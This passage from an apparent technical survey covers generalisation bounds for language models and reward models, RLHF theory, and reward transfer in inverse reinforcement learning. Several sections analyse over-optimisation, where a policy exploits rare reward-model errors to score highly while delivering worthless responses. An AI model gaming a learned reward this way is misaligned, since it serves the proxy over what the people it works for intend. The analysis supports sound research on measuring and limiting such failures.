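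true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

If the compressed file's length C is not fixed in advance, the bound includes a small extra term of about 2 ln C in addition to C ln 2. A network that has found a pattern may compress well and get a strong guarantee, but memorising random labels requires a long file, which makes the guarantee weak. *PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this by allowing the learner to return a probability distribution over models. They replace C ln 2 with the KL divergence of that distribution from a *prior*, a distribution chosen before seeing the data.

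*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first generalization bounds tight enough to rule anything out for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million weights. It counts each document as one sample, which leaves so few samples that the models need extreme compression. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) point out that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, and they count tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the paper replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each step to depend on earlier ones.

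They applied the bound to Meta's LLaMA2 models, using versions with about two bits per weight and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table shows their bound on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong. The other two columns give estimates of the file-size term for their data set and for one million comparisons, assuming exactly two bits per weight.

| Model | Bound on the error | File-size term, 1.2 trillion tokens | File-size term, one million comparisons |
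|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 0.475 | 0.06 | 70 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 0.479 | 0.09 | 95 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 0.583 | 0.20 | 220 |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time, so the bounds rule out a wide range of error rates. This depends on the amount of data as well as on compression, since the same files give a vacuous bound with a million comparisons.

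The guarantee also covers only new draws of the next token after passages already in the data, not after new passages. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) adds that the guarantee applies to the two-bit versions, not to the original models. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2, which suggests that fine-tuning for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

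The guarantees in the table weaken as models grow, but a later one by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, gets stronger. They study models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, so the number of weights per token stays constant. Their bound on the gap between training and true loss depends on this number, on how much the loss varies, and on how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded. The last two fall as models grow, so the bound shrinks.

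*Requential Coding* (2026) obtains the same trend with a fixed amount of data. It compresses models using self-generated training data, and for models of several sizes trained on 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the true test loss improve with size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more broadly that a model with many weights can have a good bound if the trained model is compressible. One of its examples is an image classifier with millions of weights, whose error on a standard test is provably at most 16.6% with 95% confidence. But these bounds are for predicting text or classifying images, and a reward model has far less data for its task.

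### A PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model

In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a PAC-Bayes bound for a reward model they designed. Their network infers from the prompt how much weight to give objectives such as safety and helpfulness. It also infers a short list of features of the response from the prompt and response together. Each inference produces a probability distribution over hidden variables, and a final component turns samples from both distributions into a reward.

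Let D be the KL divergence between the inferred distributions and fixed priors, averaged over the training comparisons. The theorem is

true error ≤ training error + √((nD + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8)/(2n − 1))

Most PAC-Bayes bounds divide a single divergence by the sample size n. In this bound, each comparison adds its own divergence D, so the total is nD, and dividing by the sample size nearly cancels the n. With unlimited data, the penalty falls only to √(D/2), which is 0.5 if D is 0.5.

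The bound is at least 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, regardless of the network or the amount of data. If the hidden variables followed their priors, the model would treat the two responses identically and be wrong at least half the time. Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions with a given KL divergence can differ, so an average divergence of D from the priors can lower the training error by at most √(D/2). The penalty adds at least √(D/2), which cancels any reduction. The bound also omits the capacity of the networks that compute the hidden variables, although these networks contain nearly all of the weights.

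Liu and colleagues claim that their bound is tighter than the one for an ordinary reward model, but a bound that never guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss is weak support for choosing one design over another. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained both designs from a Qwen language model with 4 billion weights, on comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, their design was more accurate than the ordinary one on both the safety part (85.4% against 76.7%) and the reasoning part (89.7% against 86.6%).

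### Stability when the rewards are known

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use a different method, called *algorithmic stability*. If replacing one of n training examples and training again can hardly change the model's performance on any example, then its performance on the training set must be close to its performance on new data. This method does not require counting all the models that training might have produced.

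Li and colleagues' theorem concerns the stage after reward learning, when developers train a policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the original language model. They assume that the true reward of every response is available and linear in k fixed features. The sample count n is therefore the number of prompts, and the theorem does not cover the error from learning a reward from comparisons.

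Their main assumption is *feature coverage*. The directions in which features vary on the training prompts must account for every possible feature vector, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The loss in the policy's score is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, a rate they describe as independent of dimension.

But the constant in front of the rate depends on dimension, because it grows as the smallest non-zero variance among the covered directions shrinks. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the variances add up to at most 1, so with 4,096 covered directions the smallest is at most 1/4,096. With a million prompts, true weights of length at most 1 and hidden constants set to 1, the bound on the difference between training and true score is then at least 82, even though the score lies between −9 and 9.

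Li and colleagues also analyse gradient methods. Ordinary gradient ascent needs about n² steps to match the 1/√n rate, or a trillion steps for a million prompts, and the stochastic version needs n⁴. They confirmed the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, but did not evaluate the bound for a real language model.

### Noisy labels and well-separated features

Im and Li study *preference optimisation*, which trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The implicit reward for a response is a constant times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original one.

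In their theorem, each prompt has two possible answers. The network's features for the prompts form two clouds on a sphere, one for each correct answer, and training lasts for a limited number of steps. Someone flips each label with probability ε. If the clouds are far enough apart and ε is far enough below one half for the number of samples, the error on new prompts is at most a constant times

exp(−kc²/(5(2 + c)))

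where c measures how tightly each cloud gathers around its centre. With k = 4,096 and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.37 for c = 0.05, 0.02 for c = 0.1 and 0.0000003 for c = 0.2. More features help here, because random deviations in many dimensions tend to cancel along the one direction that separates the clouds. Noise raises the number of samples needed by at least 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 times as many if a quarter of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

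Im and Li checked this picture on Llama-3.1-8B, another model from Meta. The feature vectors had nearly equal lengths, averaging 139.6, and lay about 17 degrees from the centre of their cloud. These checks do not test the assumption that the clouds spread equally in all directions around their centres, and they do not show that the clouds are far enough apart. The centres were 5.1 apart in one data set and 18.3 apart in another. If those distances are on the same scale as the lengths, the centres were separated by only about 2 and 8 degrees.

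They then fine-tuned the whole model on data with more and more flipped labels. Accuracy stayed high with more flipped labels when the clouds were further apart, and it fell towards 50% as ε approached one half. These results support the trend the theory predicts but do not give a value of the bound for Llama.

### Where pretraining enters

A reward model can learn from a million comparisons largely because its network was pretrained on trillions of tokens. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues do not include the amount of pretraining data, because they treat the comparisons or prompts as the only random sample and the pretrained network as a fixed function φ. If we replaced φ with 4,096 random features of the same length, the formula of Zhu and colleagues would give the same number of comparisons, but its assumption of a linear reward with small weights would be harder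 to believe.

A theorem that includes pretraining would have to connect accuracy at predicting the next token with features that express human preferences. Neither task's definition guarantees this connection, so two networks with the same prediction error could differ in whether their features distinguish an honest answer from a flattering one.

A developer can at least measure how useful the features are. Im and Li compared three models on the data set where the clouds were closer together. The distance between the centres was 3.3 for a model with 3 billion weights, 5.1 for one with 8 billion, and 7.2 for the larger model after instruction tuning. Resistance to flipped labels improved in the same order. In their theorem, better pretraining would make the clouds tighter or farther apart, which reduces the number of comparisons needed.

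Compression bounds are another approach, based on the size of a file that describes the trained reward model. The file format must not depend on the comparisons, but it may depend on anything that came before them, including the pretrained network, so the file has to describe only what reward training changed. The next table gives the resulting limit on the difference between training and true error for one million independent comparisons and δ = 0.05. An adaptor is a set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original network fixed.

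| What the file describes | Bits | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| A very small adaptor | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| A scalar head, 4 bits per weight | 16,384 | 0.075 |
| A scalar head, 16 bits per weight | 65,536 | 0.15 |
| An adaptor with 4 million weights, 16 bits each | 64 million | 4.7 |
| A whole network with 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | 14 billion | 70 |

The bounds for a scalar head are informative, and they hold even if labellers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model or the true reward is not linear. If the pretrained features are poor, the developer will see a high training error. But the bounds cover only the ranking of pairs like those in the training data, and 10,000 held-out comparisons give a tighter guarantee. The bounds also require the network to be fixed before the sample is drawn, so they fail if the pretraining data included the comparisons, which is a real risk with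 public data sets.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes PAC-Bayes guarantees for language models that act as judges, a role close to that of a reward model. It also explains that two adaptors with the same held-out error get the same guarantee from a held-out test, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. A PAC-Bayes bound reflects this difference in description length, so it can help explain why a model generalises, while the held-out test measures only how well it does.

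## When a learned reward is optimised or moved to a new setting

A held-out test measures a reward model's error only on responses like those in the test, but developers then use the model to find responses that score unusually high. A similar shift occurs when a robot in a new environment uses a reward inferred from demonstrations. In both cases, the average error on the old data can be small while the errors that affect the new behaviour are large.

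### From the training data to a new policy

Let D(y) be the probability of a response y in the training data, π(y) its probability under a new policy, and e(y) the size of the reward model's error on it. Multiplying and dividing by D(y) gives

average error under π = sum over y of D(y) × [π(y)/D(y)] × e(y) ≤ (largest π(y)/D(y)) × (average error under D)

The largest ratio measures coverage. It is 1 if the new policy's responses match those in the training data, and infinite if the policy produces a response that the data could never contain.

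*Best-of-M sampling* is a simple way to optimise against a reward model. The developer draws M responses from the original language model and keeps the one with the highest score. A response can be kept only if it is among the M draws, so by the union bound, the ratio of its probability of being kept to its probability in a single draw is at most M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean absolute error under the original model is 0.05 and M is 64, the bound on the error after selection is 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1. With a mean absolute error of 0.05, the bound is informative only when M is below 20.

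The actual error depends on where the mistakes are. All the reward models in the table have a mean absolute error of 0.05.

| Where the errors are | Average overestimate for the best of 64 |
|---|---|
| Every score is 0.05 too high | 0.05 |
| Errors are bell-shaped and independent of the true reward | 0.057 |
| 5% of responses are worthless but get the highest score | 0.96 |

The second row assumes that true rewards are also bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The chosen response's true reward is then about 0.32 above average. In the third row, at least one worthless response appears among the 64 draws with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, and one is chosen whenever any appear. This is the worst possible arrangement of the errors, so the bound of 3.2 is loose even in the worst case.

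Only measurements can show which row a real reward model resembles. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues on *over-optimisation*, in which optimising a policy widens the gap between its learned reward and its true reward. Gao and colleagues optimised a policy against a learned reward, scored it with a stronger reward that stood in for the truth, and measured how the gap grew. Unlike the inequality, which covers every possible policy, such an experiment gives the error only for the policies it trains, and it can miss mistakes that both rewards share.

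### Small errors and large regret

*Regret* is the true value that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Suppose a small share ε of the training responses have a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, and the model scores all other responses correctly and below 1. The mean error is then ε. A policy that maximises the learned reward writes only the worthless responses, so its regret is near 1 if a response with a true reward near 1 was available. The regret stays near 1 for any positive ε, however small, as long as some worthless responses are rare enough to make up that share.

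A low mean error guarantees low regret if no response is that rare. If the mean error is ε and each response has a probability of at least p in the training data, the error on any single response is at most ε/p. Regret is at most the error on the best response plus the error on the chosen one, or 2ε/p. For a single choice among 65,536 equally likely options, the number of state-action pairs on the 128-by-128 grid, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 with this bound requires a mean error below 0.0000008. Function approximation can remove the number of states and actions from the sample bound, but that number still determines how small the error has to be here.

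Another option is to restrict the policy. If the ratio π(y)/D(y) is at most C for both the chosen policy and the best permitted one, regret is at most 2Cε. Developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, which limits C. If the training responses came from the original model, the best policy for the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to D(y) × exp(r(y)/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is then at most exp(1/β). With β = 1 this limit is 2.7, so a mean error of 0.05 allows a loss of at most 0.27 in the penalised objective. With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000 and the bound is vacuous. A strong penalty therefore ensures that low mean error leads to low regret, but it also prevents the policy from improving much.

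A small error can also be misleading when the rewards are small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If r is 1 for staying and 0 for switching, then 0.001 × r and −0.001 × r differ by at most 0.002, but an agent that maximises the second always switches, which is always the wrong choice under the first.

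### Separate terms for prompts, responses and labels

Tang and colleagues split the error of a policy's measured score into parts that need different remedies. A developer tests the policy on n prompts, with K responses to each, and computes the average learned reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty uses the *log-ratio*, the log of a response's probability under the new policy minus the log of its probability under the original model. Developers often clip the log-ratio to lie between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score differs from the true one by at most the sum of three terms:

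- **Sampling:** (1 + 2βτ) × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK))]
- **Reward shift:** C₂ × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution)
- **Clipping:** β × (average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio)

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.044. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.030. For fixed total resources, the bound is smallest with one response per prompt if reading a new prompt and writing a response take equal resources, and with four if reading the prompt takes eight times as much.

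C₂ is the root-mean-square of the density ratio, so it is never larger than the ratio's maximum. For the best of 64 it is about 5.7, while the maximum is 64, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 gives an informative bound of 0.28. But the root-mean-square error can be larger than 0.05 even when the mean absolute error is 0.05. In the example with 5% worthless responses, the root-mean-square error is 0.22 and the bound is 1.3.

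Training a policy can move it much further from the training responses than best-of-64 sampling does. By Jensen's inequality, C₂ is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the new policy's responses from the training responses. At a divergence of 10, C₂ is at least 148, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 the bound is at least 7.4. Keeping the bound below 1 at the same error requires a divergence below 6, and even that may not be enough, because C₂ can be far larger than exp(KL/2).

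The number of human labels does not appear in the formula. Labels affect the bound only by reducing the reward model's error, and Tang and colleagues do not derive how quickly the error falls as labels are added. They also note that this error usually cannot be measured directly from comparisons. One reason is that comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. This constant does not affect which response is best, but it counts towards the squared error.

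Poor coverage can come from a change in prompts or a change in responses, and C₂ is at most the product of a factor for each. If mathematics makes up 1% of the labelled prompts and half of the prompts in use, and nothing else changes, the prompt factor is 5. Labelling more mathematics prompts would reduce it. Reducing the response factor requires labels on responses closer to those the new policy produces.

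Testing more prompts also does not remove the clipping term. A low threshold τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective. In the example, the threshold that minimises the bound clips 4.4% of responses, and this share falls as the test grows. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing τ from the test data, but they call this a heuristic because the theorem assumes that τ is fixed in advance.

### Moving a reward to new dynamics

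Potential shaping causes a different kind of failure, because its terms cancel only if each action leads to the same state as in the expert's environment. In the example with the states Left and Right, the shaped reward for switching to Right at the first step is 4, of which 3 is the rise in potential. If a learner stores this reward for "switch in Left" and uses it in a longer task where the switch is broken, the agent stays in Left but still receives the 3, which no later term cancels. It can then try again at the next step. More demonstrations from the original environment would not reveal the problem.

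Cao and colleagues' remedy is to observe the expert in sufficiently different environments. For two environments, earlier work defined "sufficiently different" by a yes-or-no condition, which holds when a constant shift is the only reward change that counts as shaping in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this condition is too weak for finite data.

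In their example, a robot has two actions, here called "brake" and "release", and earns 1 for each step it begins in Right. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. In the first environment, wind blows the robot to Left with probability 75% whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that braking in Left raises it by a small amount b. The reversed reward, −1 in Right, fits the first expert perfectly, because the two actions have the same effect there and both rewards predict the same choices. It also nearly fits the second expert. With b = 0.01, the true reward predicts that the second expert brakes in Left about 49.8% of the time, and the reversed reward predicts 50.2%. An observer would need about 200,000 choices in Left for each prediction to be two standard errors from the midpoint between them.

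In a third environment, the robot stays in Left if it brakes there, and any other action takes it to Right permanently. (The printed formula has the braking in Right, but the reported loss matches braking in Left.) Under the true reward, the robot should leave Left with probability 79% at each step, but under the reversed reward it leaves with probability 4%. Its loss, averaged over the two starting states, is 4.81. For comparison, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10.

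Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms of an environment form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and the *principal angles* between two such spaces measure how far they point in different directions. The first angle is always zero, because constant shifts belong to both spaces. The second angle, θ, shows how close the environments come to sharing another form of shaping. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

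ε/sin²(θ/2)

Compared with an angle of 90 degrees, the bound is 66 times larger at 10 degrees and about 6,600 times larger at 1 degree.

The constant is so large that the formula multiplies ε by about 10¹⁸, even at 90 degrees, in a problem with two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1, uniform starting states and rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Guaranteeing a loss of 0.1 would then require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁹, and the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε². Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy reduces the factor to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and leave open when they can be improved.

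They also bound the loss after learning from a single expert. Part of that bound shrinks as the fit improves. Another part is proportional to sin² of the largest angle between the old and new environments and remains even with unlimited data. A reward learned from one expert therefore has a guarantee only for environments close to the original.

Their experiments support the claim that the angle affects transfer. They learned rewards from two experts on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert. They then tested the rewards on a grid with a south wind and on one with no wind but reassigned actions. The rewards transferred better when the training winds were stronger, which made the two training environments more different.

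*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the poorly known parts of the reward. The paper assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows the temperature. After n rounds, the largest loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a bias may remain however many rounds are run.

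The guarantee holds only after a warm-up. With 20 features of length at most 1, a horizon of 10, a temperature of 1 and deterministic transitions, the bound's explicit constants give a warm-up of roughly 100 million demonstrations in the most favourable case. Villin and colleagues call the bound conservative, and a much shorter warm-up was enough in their experiments. Their method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

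### A wrong model of the demonstrator

The transfer results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. Any such model of a human is at best approximately right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in the model are harmless when data are unlimited. They studied the perfect expert, the noisy maximum-causal-entropy expert assumed in most of the bounds above, and a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who is also noisy but values each action as if all later choices would be optimal.

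| Learner's model | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about how people choose, but it can still mislead the learner when the best action is not the most frequent one. If a dieter wants to avoid cake but eats it on most evenings, the learner concludes that the dieter prefers cake, and observing more evenings makes the learner more certain of this.

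None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities if the rewards are unrestricted. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024, although in 2022 they had expected values close to the true ones to lead to similar policies. To compare the learned reward with the true one, they remove shaping from both, rescale what is left of each to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. The resulting number is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if the rankings are reversed. However small the error in the discount factor, there are true rewards for which the learned reward is at least 0.5 away by this measure, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. The same holds for an error in the transition probabilities.

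Suppose, for example, that a borrower with a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 1 is offered 1,000 now in exchange for 1,010.10 at the next step. The two amounts cancel after discounting, so the borrower accepts half the time. A learner who knows about the 1,000 but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 infers a repayment of 1,020.41. If somebody later uses that reward with the correct discount factor, the loan appears to lose 10.2, and the predicted chance of accepting falls from 50% to 0.004%. Larger loans make the error worse, and an unrestricted reward class allows loans of any size.

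Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a reward almost as far from the truth as possible. This applies to every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both noisy models. The proofs concern the worst reward in a very large class. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class could remove some of the bad cases, as long as it still contains the true reward. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but do not measure how large the errors usually are.

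### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

One response is to assume less about how people make mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. It then picks the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a weak baseline, such as a language model before fine-tuning.

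One theorem shows that the remaining rewards are nearly compatible with the optimal policy if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. A second theorem does not require good demonstrators, only that every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. Demonstrators with different skills can therefore rule out all such rewards together, even if no single demonstrator does.

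The experiments for both cases used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In the first case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, while in the second, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
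|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, so if twenty people each miss 19 portals, it rewards missing portals. A weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero. The feasible-set method avoids constant rewards by maximising the gap to the baseline, but the table does not show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform.

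The language-model experiment used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and an extra output that scores actions. They measured how often it scored the correct response above another with at most one wrong call. Over ten runs, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because most of the calls it learned from were wrong.

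These results show that a learner can extract useful preferences from demonstrators who are mostly wrong, at least when their errors are as tidy as in this simulation. The test compares fixed pairs of responses without optimising a policy, so it does not show whether a policy could exploit the learned scores. A declared limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose leaves misleading rewards in the set. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance.
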